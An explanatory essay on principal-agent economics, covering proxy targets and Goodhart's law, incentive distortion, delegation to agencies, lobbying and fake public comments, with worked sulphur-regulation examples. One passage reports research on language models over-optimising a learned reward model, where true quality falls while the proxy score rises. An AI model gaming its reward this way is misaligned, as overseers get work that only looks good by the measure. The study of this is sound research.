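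Here the judge gets her best payoff of 2 if the lawyers take each other into account, but less if each acts as though he were her only source. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, so the prosecutor would get every conviction he wanted by revealing nothing. The defence lawyer would vouch for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones, the most he could include and still have the judge believe him. Her expected payoff would then be 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without a hearing.

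The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Collina and colleagues cite a result by Ravindran and Cui (2020) that competition between exactly opposed senders can reveal the state completely. In a standard setting, full revelation requires the principal to have a different best action in every state. A regulator who can fine-tune a limit might meet this requirement, but one who can only approve or reject a plant usually would not.

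### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect advisers comes close to a user's goals. In one experiment, they asked a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios under a baseline instruction, and treated these scores as the user's goals. The model then scored the same scenarios under 100 rephrased instructions, each standing for an imperfect adviser. The best weighted combination had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single adviser. When the goals were people's average ratings of films, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A simple unweighted average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser.

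The test on ethical scenarios was favourable by design, since the advisers were reworded versions of the user. But the results were similar when Collina and colleagues used 100 variations on six different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. On survey questions about American politics and culture, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any single model did. These tests measure the average squared gap between the combination and the user, while the theorem depends on the largest gap in any single case, which could be much larger.

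Collina and colleagues also show that the condition will probably hold if there are enough advisers, each right on average and with independent errors. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, about 415 advisers are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. There are far fewer AI companies than that, and models trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors. The experiments suggest that fewer advisers may be enough if the weights are unequal.

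In a second set of simulations, up to six advisers competed to be the one the user chose. Each committed to a rule for what to recommend in each state, and the others could respond with a rule that was better both for themselves and for the user. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the minimum the theorem guarantees. It usually exceeded that minimum, and equaled it in a few cases. Adding a second adviser usually raised her payoff significantly. The games were small, with a single message from the adviser and no private information for the user, so the results are better evidence for the theorem's logic than for how real advisers would behave.

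## What happens when decisions are judged by a proxy target

When the regulator chose between two proposals, her errors centred on the right limit. That assumes she can tell roughly how much harm a limit does. But illness from sulphur may take years to appear, and doctors can seldom trace a patient's illness to a particular chimney. She will probably judge limits by something she can measure this year, such as readings from monitors near the plants. These readings are a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for her real goal. The limit that looks best by the readings may not be the best one, and the distance between the two is the displacement, d.

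Speed is one reason to use a proxy. Another is that a contract needs a measure that both sides can prove in court. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) describe an agent whose true contribution everyone can see afterwards. The principal pays him by a cruder measure because it would cost too much to define that contribution in advance in a way a court could verify. Agents may also welcome a proxy. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) note that targets often appealed to public managers because the alternative was to pursue conflicting and half-stated objectives and fail whatever they did.

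### How a proxy goes wrong

A proxy can leave something out, as when monitors that register only sulphur dioxide miss the soot from the same chimneys. Bevan and Hood use the term "synecdoche", the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, for the assumption that such gaps don't matter. They also borrow a distinction between "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only show where to start asking questions. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have a high rate even if its doctors are excellent.

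Sometimes a proxy tracks the goal only under the conditions in which people first compared the two. Suppose old boilers emit a lot of both sulphur and soot, so low sulphur readings have always meant little soot. If the plants then fit filters that remove only sulphur, the readings fall but the soot remains, although nobody has cheated. The top scorer on a noisy proxy also tends to be worse than its score suggests. If half the variation in readings between plants is measurement error, and both the true emissions and the errors follow a bell curve, the plant with the best reading is on average only half as far ahead of the others as it seems.

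People can also game a proxy by improving the reading without improving what it stands for. A plant manager, for example, might burn cleaner coal only on inspection days. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem after the British government tried to control inflation through targets for the money supply. Bevan and Hood quote him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". People change what they do once they know that someone will use the data to control them.

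Goodhart's law is now a common name for all these faults, but they need different remedies. Measuring soot as well would fix the omission, but it would do nothing about a manager who knows the inspection dates.

### The angle between measure and goal

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion is the angle between the direction of effort that most raises the measure and the direction that most raises what the principal values.

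Kaarbøe and Olsen give the formula. Suppose an agent can put effort into several tasks. Let f be the list of what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, and g the list of how much it raises the measure. If we draw each list as an arrow, the angle φ between them satisfies

cos φ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …) / (|f| |g|),

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. At zero degrees the measure is perfectly aligned with the goal. At 90 degrees, the effort that a bonus on the measure induces is worth nothing to the principal.

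Suppose the agent doesn't mind risk, and effort on each task costs him half its square. The best bonus per unit of the measure is then (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …)/|g|². With that bonus, the principal and agent together get a share cos²φ of the surplus they would get if she could reward her real goal directly.

For example, an engineer can cut sulphur, cut soot, or move the monitor upwind of the chimney. The regulator values the two cuts equally and sees no value in moving the monitor.

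| What raises the measure | Angle | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting sulphur and soot equally | 0° | 100% |
| Cutting sulphur, and cutting soot half as much | 18° | 90% |
| Cutting sulphur only | 45° | 50% |
| Cutting sulphur, and moving the monitor as much | 60° | 25% |
| Cutting sulphur, and moving the monitor three times as much | 77° | 5% |

Getting the weights somewhat wrong reduces the surplus only slightly. Leaving out soot halves the surplus, and an easy way to cheat makes the measure nearly worthless. A more precise monitor wouldn't help in any of these cases, because noise does no harm here. This explains why a measure with little noise may still get little weight in a contract, one of the puzzles that Kaarbøe and Olsen credit Baker with addressing. Schools, for example, may set standardised tests but not pay teachers by the results.

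However, the problem may remain even if a school doesn't pay teachers by the scores. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that good scores can persuade the school that a teacher is talented and so raise the teacher's salary later. They also find that distortion is sometimes useful. If an agent already focuses too much on quality for the sake of his reputation, a bonus for quantity alone may correct the balance better than one that matches the principal's goal.

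### When the best bonus is none

The table assumes that work on sulphur doesn't make work on soot any harder. More often, tasks compete for the same hours. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that it may then be best to pay no bonus at all.

They ask why home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do. They answer that a homeowner can't measure other things she wants, such as courtesy and attention to detail, while commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

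Suppose a builder is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between careful work and speed. Let the value of the job be the hours he spends on one multiplied by the hours he spends on the other. On a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get a value of 16. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, he gives up some of it with every hour of careful work, so he does none. Even if the bonus leads him to work ten hours, he spends them all on speed and the value is zero. The result would be the same if speed were measured more accurately or if the builder were indifferent to risk.

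The example is extreme because the builder regards the two tasks as interchangeable and because the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula, if the measure is free of noise and the agent puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − kB₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values to the principal of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls when effort on the measured task rises by one unit. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, half what it would be if the tasks were independent. If work on one task makes the other easier, so that k is −0.5, the bonus should be 1.5. Whether to reward test scores therefore depends partly on whether teaching basic skills makes it easier or harder to teach children to think.

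Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easiest to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest under weaker ones. A regulator could pay a contractor for each monitor he checks and put a salaried scientist in charge of the health study. Another solution is to let the agent own whatever the principal can't measure. They observe that fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives. That solution is hard to copy in government because no agency can own the public's health.

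### Two advocates and a displaced target

Opposed advocates do not correct a proxy simply by arguing about it. Take again the two groups that each propose a limit, where 0 is the right one, but suppose that the regulator now scores proposals by their distance from d. The groups face the same trade-off as before around a different centre. They propose d − 1/√(2λ) and d + 1/√(2λ), and each wins half the time. The average of the two squared distances from 0 is

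expected loss = d² + 1/(2λ).

Let d be 0.3, so that the monitors make a limit that is 3 milligrams too loose look best.

| Discrimination λ | Expected loss | Share due to displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.095 | 95% |
| No limit | 0.09 | 100% |

A regulator who is better at telling proposals apart forces both groups to moderate their claims, but the claims move towards the proxy target instead of the true one. Her competence and the groups' competition remove noise but not the displacement, d, between the two targets. Averaging the two proposals wouldn't remove it either. If she knew that d was 0.3, she could subtract it, so the damage comes from displacement that she doesn't know about or can't measure.

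Raising λ by 1 reduces the loss by 0.083 at λ = 2 but by less than 0.005 at λ = 10. Improving the monitors so that d falls from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the loss by 0.05 at any λ. If the two improvements cost the same, a regulator should work on her judgement first if her λ is below about 2.7, and on the monitors first if it is higher.

### Delegating to an agent who follows a proxy

The formula also covers an agent who decides alone by a proxy, if we drop the earlier assumption that limits lie between −1 and 1. On an unbounded range, his noisy choices follow a bell curve centred on d with variance 1/(2λ). An agent with d = 0.3 and λ = 10 therefore has an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14.

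A principal who makes errors but has no displacement loses 1/(2λ) if she decides alone. She should delegate to this agent if that is more than 0.14, which means if her λ is below about 3.6. If she could instead hear opposed advocates who raise her λ by 1, she should delegate only if it starts below about 2.6. More generally, if the agent's discrimination is λₐ, delegating is better than deciding alone when

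λ < 1/(2d² + 1/λₐ).

The table gives the level of λ below which the principal should delegate. The agent's λ is 10 in the first two columns of thresholds, and in the last column he makes no errors as judged by his own proxy.

| Agent's displacement d | If she would otherwise decide alone | If she would otherwise hear advocates | If she would otherwise decide alone and the agent makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
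| 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

This trades noise for bias as Dessein's rule does, with d² in place of b². A principal can often reduce b by choosing an agent who shares her goals, but this doesn't reduce d if the agent relies on the same faulty monitors as everyone else. A more skilful agent doesn't help much either when d is large. At d = 0.5, replacing an agent whose λ is 10 with one who makes no errors raises the threshold only from 1.7 to 2.0.

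The thresholds assume that the principal judges harm by something better than the proxy. If her displacement is the same as the agent's, it cancels out of the comparison, and she should delegate whenever his λ is higher than hers.

She may also find it hard to discover that she was wrong to delegate. Suppose she records how far each decision was from the best action as measured by the proxy. The agent's average squared distance is 0.05. A principal who always chose the right limit would average 0.09, because she would miss the proxy's target by 0.3 every time. So the agent looks better on this record than any principal without displacement, including one who never makes a mistake.

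### When a better search makes the displacement worse

The displacement may also grow with the agent's skill. Among ordinary measures, low readings may be a fair sign of less illness. But a more skilled agent searches more thoroughly, and will more often find unusual measures that lower the readings without reducing illness, such as a taller chimney that carries the smoke over the monitors to the next town.

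Suppose, for illustration, that d = 0.03λ, where λ is the agent's. The loss is then (0.03λ)² + 1/(2λ). It falls from 0.25 at λ = 2 to a minimum of about 0.11 at λ = 6.5, then rises to 0.14 at λ = 10 and 0.39 at λ = 20. Past the minimum, the principal would be better off with a less capable agent, or with one who stopped searching earlier. The numbers are invented, but the loss will eventually rise whenever displacement keeps growing after most of the noise is gone.

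AI developers encounter the same problem when they train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares such delegation to the principal-agent problem in economics. LaCroix sees one important difference: human agents have their own values, whereas the "values" of an AI system are the objective its developers programmed. The conflict arises because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly. On this view, the system's bias is itself a kind of displacement. LaCroix adds that even a perfect objective would not be enough if people could not monitor or verify the system's output.

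Gao, Schulman and Hilton made an early measurement of this over-optimisation in 2022. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. As they selected more strictly, the large model's score typically rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

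When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the true gain roughly followed

x(A − Bx),

where x measures how far the selection had moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and A and B are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at x = A/(2B), and at twice that distance all of it has gone. Larger reward models suffered less from the problem. The language models were small by present standards and the "truth" was itself a model, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it turns in a current system.

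### When rivals game the same proxy

Opposed advocates can shift a proxy in opposite directions. Suppose the industry group can shift the readings to raise d by u, and the environmental group can shift them to lower d by v. If the monitors are otherwise accurate, d = u − v. The average decision moves one for one with d, so each unit of shift is worth one unit to the group that causes it. If shifting the readings by u reduces the industry group's payoff by u²/(2s), where s is its skill at gaming, it will choose u = s. The same holds for the environmental group, given its own skill.

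If both groups have a skill of 0.5, their efforts cancel and d is zero. Each has spent the equivalent of 0.25 on gaming, but the regulator's decisions are no worse. If the environmental group's skill is 0.2 instead, d is 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the regulator's loss. If new techniques doubled both groups' skill, the efforts of evenly matched groups would still cancel, but for the unequal pair d would rise to 0.6 and the added loss to 0.36.

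Unequal skill at gaming the monitors is therefore more dangerous than unequal eloquence. As the regulator's discrimination rises, the industry group's better lawyers and clearer charts bias her less. But she also follows the monitors' readings more closely, so the bias from the group's gaming does not shrink.

The group that is worse at gaming has a reason to expose it. If the environmental group can prove that someone has moved the monitors, and the regulator then seals them, the average limit becomes 0.3 tighter. Milgrom and Roberts's argument about mistaken decisions thus extends to mistaken proxies, because a displaced target always hurts one side. But the injured side needs proof, and the regulator must be free to change how she scores proposals. If a statute binds her to the readings, she may have to keep using them after everyone knows they are wrong.

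Exposing only some of the faults can make matters worse. Suppose badly placed monitors shift the target by +0.5 and old instruments that read too high shift it by −0.4. The faults nearly cancel, so d is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01. The environmental group will expose the first fault and say nothing about the second, which leaves d at −0.4 and raises the loss to 0.16. If the industry group can prove the second fault, d falls to zero. But neither group has a reason to expose a fault that matters to neither of them, such as missing soot data when both care only about sulphur.

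### Targets in the English health service

Bevan and Hood examine a system in which the government put managers under great pressure to meet proxy targets and did little to check those proxies. From 2001, the Department of Health published a star rating for each public health care organisation in England. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, giving the most weight to a few key targets. Managers who did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

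Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people were using the departments. Ambulance services had been set a target in 1996 of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became a key one for their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70% by the end of that year.

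Unlike England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and their reported waits for planned hospital admission had generally not improved. In March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* credits targets with helping to cut the number waiting more than nine months in the health service from 175,000 in 1997 to 223 in 2004. But it argues that ambulance crews needed no target, because they already put speed first.

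Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency department patients spending less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Waits probably did get shorter, but by less than the official figures suggest.

Some of the gap came from gaming. In a third of ambulance services, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The services also defined "life-threatening" very differently, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a separate target on how long patients waited for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

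Leaving some care out of the targets did more damage. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients, and probably more, lost their vision over two years. New and returning patients needed the same appointments, much as the builder had to divide hours between careful work and speed. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their adult critical care.

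Nobody audited the figures systematically. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. In five of the nine cases, the changes came to light only after outsiders applied pressure. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious observer might think the government preferred not to look for gaming, since proof of it would have cast doubt on the government's own success. They compare this to Soviet planning, where supervisors had a stake in the same indicators as the factories they supervised, and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming. A superior who benefits from good figures is poorly placed to do an opponent's job of exposing gaming.

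They conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, or how far losses elsewhere offset it. They don't argue for abolishing targets, because the alternatives also have serious problems. The comparison with Scotland and Wales also suggests that English patients would very probably have waited longer without targets. Later governments reduced the pressure to meet them. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study*, the four-hour target had risen to 98% of patients by 2005, but it fell to 95% in June 2010 and became one of several quality indicators in April 2011.

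## Delegating to public agencies that hear opposed interests

A legislature that wants cleaner air usually passes a general statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules, such as the emission limit for each kind of industrial plant, after hearing from the companies and campaigners affected. In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) review forty years of research on why legislatures delegate. Legislatures delegate more when an agency has expertise they lack, and less when the president belongs to the other party. They rarely take back discretion once they have granted it.

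Under Dessein's rule, the loss from delegating to an informed agent is the square of the agent's bias, which suggests that a legislature should choose the agency whose aims are closest to its own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, finds that the principle fails once a model treats an agency as many people with different preferences, and that the legislature is then often better off delegating to non-allies. Two other exceptions matter more here because they concern the agency's competence and the groups that lobby it.

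### When the agency makes mistakes

The ally principle assumes that an agency can do what it sets out to do. Huber and McCarty dropped that assumption in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004). Officials in a low-capacity agency have less reason to comply with the law, so the standard principles of delegation no longer hold.

Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, set out a closely related model. The legislature passes a law that specifies a range of acceptable outcomes. The agency aims at some outcome and misses it by a random error of up to Ω in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. The variance of the error is Ω²/6, so a high Ω means low capacity. If the outcome falls outside the legal range, the legislature catches and punishes the agency with some probability. Because the legislature sees only the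 outcome, it may punish officials who tried to comply and failed, and it can't punish those who ignored the law but hit the range by luck.

An agency that wants a looser limit than the law allows has to weigh the policy it would like against the risk of punishment. Aiming a little looser raises that risk, but the rise is smaller when errors are large, because much of the outcome is then luck anyway. If the penalty is small relative to the errors, the furthest that any law can pull the agency from its own preference is

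expected penalty / (2 × chance that the agency's outcome stands × Ω).

Suppose the legislature wants a sulphur limit of 50 milligrams and the agency wants 60. The legislature has a one in five chance of catching a violation, and there is the same chance that courts or overseers replace the agency's outcome with the legislature's ideal. The penalty is a loss of 1.6 for the agency, on the usual scale where a miss of 10 milligrams is a loss of 1. The president shares the legislature's aims, so the veto doesn't matter.

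| Largest error | Best aim a law can secure | Squared bias | Variance | Legislature's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 56 mg | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 10 mg | 58 mg | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 20 mg | 59 mg | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.18 |

Low capacity raises both the variance and the bias. Huber and McCarty call the increase in variance the efficiency effect and the increase in bias the compliance effect. The compliance effect remains even if the same low-capacity agency already runs the existing policy, in which case its errors don't count against a new policy.

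A stricter law can't make up for low capacity, and may backfire. The most capable agency in the table will aim for 56 if the law forbids anything above 56, but it goes back to aiming for 60 if the limit is lowered to 55. At that point, compliance is too unlikely to justify giving up much for it.

The same calculation gives an expected loss of 0.53 for an agency that agrees with the legislature completely but makes errors of up to 20 milligrams, and 0.32 for the capable agency that wants 60 milligrams. A legislature choosing between them should delegate to the capable agency, even though its aims differ from the legislature's.

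The 2004 article adds that politicians in places with low capacity have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts. The formula suggests one reason, which is that better enforcement has more effect when officials are more able to carry out instructions. Raising the penalty by a quarter moves the most capable agency in the table another milligram towards the legislature's position, but it moves the least capable one by only a quarter of a milligram.

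Huber and McCarty compare their argument with American history. Each Congress made about 240 changes to the United States Code in the decade before the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage appointments with merit appointments, and about 340 in the decade after. Merit rules covered 80% of the federal workforce by 1920, and over that period the average rose above 1,300. They do not claim that the reform caused the increase, and the country was changing in many other ways. Their model also leaves out the usual reason for delegation, because its agency knows no more than the politicians about which policy is right.

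### Pressure from one side and from both

Groll and O'Halloran argue that legislatures consider lobbying when they decide how much to delegate, and that groups consider who has the authority when they decide whom to lobby. In their model, the agency proposes a rule and the industry then works to weaken it. The industry may submit analyses, try to influence legislators and the public, or threaten to sue.

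Let x be how far the final rule tightens the limit, with one unit equal to 10 milligrams. The industry wants no tightening. Weakening the rule by e costs the industry ce², and the fight costs the agency ke. The industry's best effort turns out to be x/c, so a stricter result always means a harder fight. An agency that would like to tighten by A therefore settles for

x = A − k/(2c).

If c = 2 and k = 1, an agency that wants to tighten the limit by 10 milligrams ends up with 7.5. A legislature that wants 10 should appoint an agency that wants 12.5, because that agency will propose 15 and the industry will bring that down by 5, to 10. The ally principle fails again, but this time in a predictable direction, because the legislature wants an agency slightly tougher on the industry than the legislature is.

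If lobbying instead cost the industry a quarter as much, an agency that wants 10 milligrams would propose a rule that achieves nothing, and the industry wouldn't need to lobby at all. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this as a definition of capture. Counting the industry's meetings and comments would then show no influence, even though its influence was complete.

Their model has only one group, but it is easy to add an environmental group that wants the limit tightened by E and can exert pressure at the same cost as the industry. Its optimal effort is (E − x)/c. The agency's total burden is then k(x/c + (E − x)/c), which equals kE/c whatever it proposes. Since the agency cannot reduce this burden, it proposes what it thinks right, x = A, and the ally principle holds again. If the environmental group has to spend twice as much to exert the same pressure, half of the industry's effect remains,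 or 1.25 milligrams in the first example. Opposition thus protects an agency from pressure roughly to the extent that both sides can afford to exert it.

### Complaints, capture and the supply of information

Groups also tell the legislature what the agency is doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared this to a fire alarm, and the legislature's own checks to a police patrol. *An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (de Figueiredo, Spiller and Urbiztondo, 1999) finds that a politician gains most when competing groups, including one hostile to her, monitor the agency.

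A politician might want an opposing group to have access to the agency because it finds mistakes that her allies ignore. Suppose one rule in five is too loose and one in five is too strict. Each group finds and can prove half of the mistakes that hurt it, and ignores the mistakes that don't. With only a friendly environmental group watching, 30% of rules stay wrong. Adding a second environmental group that searches independently reduces this to 25%. Adding an industry group instead reduces it to 20%, because the industry group looks for rules that are too strict. This example assumes that the politician wants the right rule and that each group searches just as hard when its opponent is also searching. Sophisticated listeners may discourage groups from searching as hard.

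When groups can't prove what they say, some bias in the agency may help. Groll and O'Halloran describe a model by Sloof (2000) in which politicians rationally delegate to a biased bureaucrat because lobbying then becomes more informative, even though policy drifts somewhat. They also cite work by Gailmard and Patty (2019) in which an agency becomes partly captured because it can get the industry's information only by moving closer to the industry's preferences. The deputy whom the regulator placed between herself and the very biased engineer served the same purpose. In these models, accepting partial capture to get information is worthwhile only if the industry knows a lot that the agency can't learn elsewhere and the extra bias is small.

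Yet accurate information from a group can leave a policymaker less informed. In *Informational Lobbying and Agenda Distortion*, Cotton and Dellis (2016) consider policymakers who have time for only some issues. Suppose a regulator can deal with one pollutant this year and, left alone, would have investigated mercury, which matters more. A group concerned with sulphur gives her a finished, honest study, so she acts on sulphur and never learns about mercury. The harm arises because her time is limited and the groups with evidence to offer may not be the ones with the most important problem.

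### When a more expert agency says less

The agency also advises politicians, and a more expert agency doesn't always give better advice. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) study an agency that prefers policy to stay near the status quo and advises a leader who wants policy to follow the facts. The agency can hide a finding but can't falsify it, and it gets a reward for sharing one.

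Let c measure the agency's conservatism. At c = 0 it wants what the leader wants, and at c = 1 it wants no change at all. If c is at most one half, it shares everything. Above that, a finding that would move the leader's policy by m costs the agency (2c − 1)m² if it speaks instead of staying silent. It therefore shares only findings for which

|m| < √(reward / (2c − 1)).

The leader gives more weight to a finding from a more competent agency, so the same finding moves policy further and is more likely to exceed this threshold. Unlike the silence of the industry group with the certified records, the agency's silence doesn't reveal what it found, because the agency may be hiding a reason to tighten the limit or an equally strong reason to loosen it.

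The table applies the formula to a reward of 0.5 and an agency with c = 0.75, which wants policy to move only a quarter as far as the leader does. Without any information, the leader's expected loss would be 1. The last column adds the option of letting the agency decide, which Denisenko and colleagues don't consider in this comparison.

| Agency's precision | Findings it shares | Loss if it shared everything | Loss when the leader hears it | Loss when the leader delegates |
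|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Perfect | 68% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

A perfectly informed agency is very slightly worse as an adviser than one with a precision of 1, though the difference would disappear with a larger reward. The leader gets little from the extra expertise because the agency hides the findings that call for the largest changes. An expert agency with these preferences is far more useful when it decides than when it advises, even though it will always change too little.

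Whether a more competent agency shares more or less information depends on the kind of bias it has. Denisenko and colleagues note that if the agency always wanted policy a fixed distance from the leader's ideal, as the biased engineer did, a more competent agency would share more. So a leader needs to know whether her officials lean steadily in one direction or resist movement in any direction. Long-serving civil servants who have seen many ministers come and go might well resist movement in any direction.

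Requiring an agency to disclose its findings helps when it already has them, and helps most when the agency is expert. But if the agency can choose whether to commission a study, a competent one may prefer not to if it expects to have to publish the results. In that case, Denisenko and colleagues advise leaders to demand disclosure only from relatively incompetent agencies, whose information is less valuable.

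### Lobbying politicians who know less

Politicians also differ in competence. In *The Case for Lobbying Transparency*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Zerbini (2026) studies how this changes the effect of lobbying. The voter is the principal in his model. A politician must choose between two policies, and voters see the choice before the election but not whether it was right. A competent politician knows which policy is right, while an incompetent one has only a rough idea. A group that always wants the same policy may get a chance to show the politician a study. The group designs the study to suit itself, but it can't hide or change the result.

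Suppose tightening the limit is right 60% of the time, an incompetent politician's own information is right 70% of the time, and re-election is worth half as much to him as choosing the right policy. Because tightening is usually right, competent politicians usually tighten, so tightening looks like a sign of competence. An incompetent politician whose information favors leaving the limit alone is therefore tempted to tighten it anyway. The industry pushes him to leave it alone.

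The table shows how often the incompetent politician chooses correctly, calculated from Zerbini's formulas on the assumption that the industry gets access half the time. Voters can learn from a lobbying register whether the industry got access.

| | When lobbied | When not lobbied | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a register | 94% | 69% | 81% |
| Without a register | 89% | 66% | 78% |

The biased study makes the politician much more accurate. With a register, voters who know that he met the industry will vote him out if he leaves the limit alone. He takes that risk only if the study is very convincing, so the industry has to design one that is rarely wrong. When tightening is right, the study recommends leaving the limit alone less than 10% of the time. The remaining mistakes all favour the industry. Without a register, voters punish him less for leaving the limit alone, so a weaker study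 is enough.

Lobbying has no effect on a competent politician, so here too the person least able to judge the question gains the most from lobbying by an interested group. This conclusion depends heavily on the group being unable to hide a study it dislikes. A group that could run five studies and publish only one would do much less good.

Telling voters more about results does not always help. If voters sometimes learn before the election whether the policy was right, politicians have less reason to tighten for show, but they also become easier for the industry to persuade. In the example, raising the chance that voters learn this does harm, or at best nothing, until it reaches 46%, when politicians are no longer tempted to tighten for show.

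In an extension, either of two opposed groups may get access, and a register shows which one did. Voters then know which group to suspect of influencing a decision, and policy improves. A group prefers to have the register if it is sufficiently more likely than the other to get access, because otherwise voters blame it for decisions it had nothing to do with. However, the two groups never argue in front of the same politician, so the model doesn't test whether hearing both would improve policy further.

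### Who comments on proposed rules

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and respond to the important ones. This gives every side a chance to be heard, but one side often doesn't comment.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules that limited toxic air pollutants. Industry submitted about 81% of the comments, and public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The imbalance was greater before the agency published its proposals, when it did much of its thinking and had roughly 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. These were technical rules that few newspapers covered, so the imbalance may be smaller on more prominent questions.

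Business comments also seem to have more effect. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) covers more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not, and business had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters. An unbiased agency might also change its rules more often in response to companies, because they know what a rule would cost and can pay people to document it, so the finding doesn't prove that the agencies were captured. But even an unbiased agency can't know what an absent opponent would have said in reply.

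Even when different kinds of groups comment on a rule, their views may not be independent. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, compared corporate donations to non-profits with comments on federal rules. Soon after receiving a company's donation, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's. The agency's explanation of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments when non-profits the company had funded commented too. An official who treated these non-profits as independent of the company would have given the company's view too much weight.

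In the two-group model, these findings correspond to an environmental group whose costs are several times the industry's, or to having no such group. Opposition would then do little to offset the industry's pressure. A legislature that can't change this can still use the other remedy and appoint an agency tougher than itself.

### Comments from people who did not write them

Software has made comments very easy to produce. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal used a program to generate about 7.7 million, so the commission learned nothing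 from either total.

Those comments were crude and repetitive. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss used a language model to write 1,001 different comments on a health care proposal from Idaho, more than half of all those submitted. People he asked to tell these from real comments did no better than chance, although the model was very weak by today's standards.

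In a more recent case, the board of the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted seven to five in June 2025 against rules meant to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises its platform as powered by AI. When the agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written anything. This does not show whether the comments changed any votes, and many of the supposed senders may have agreed with the comments sent under their names.

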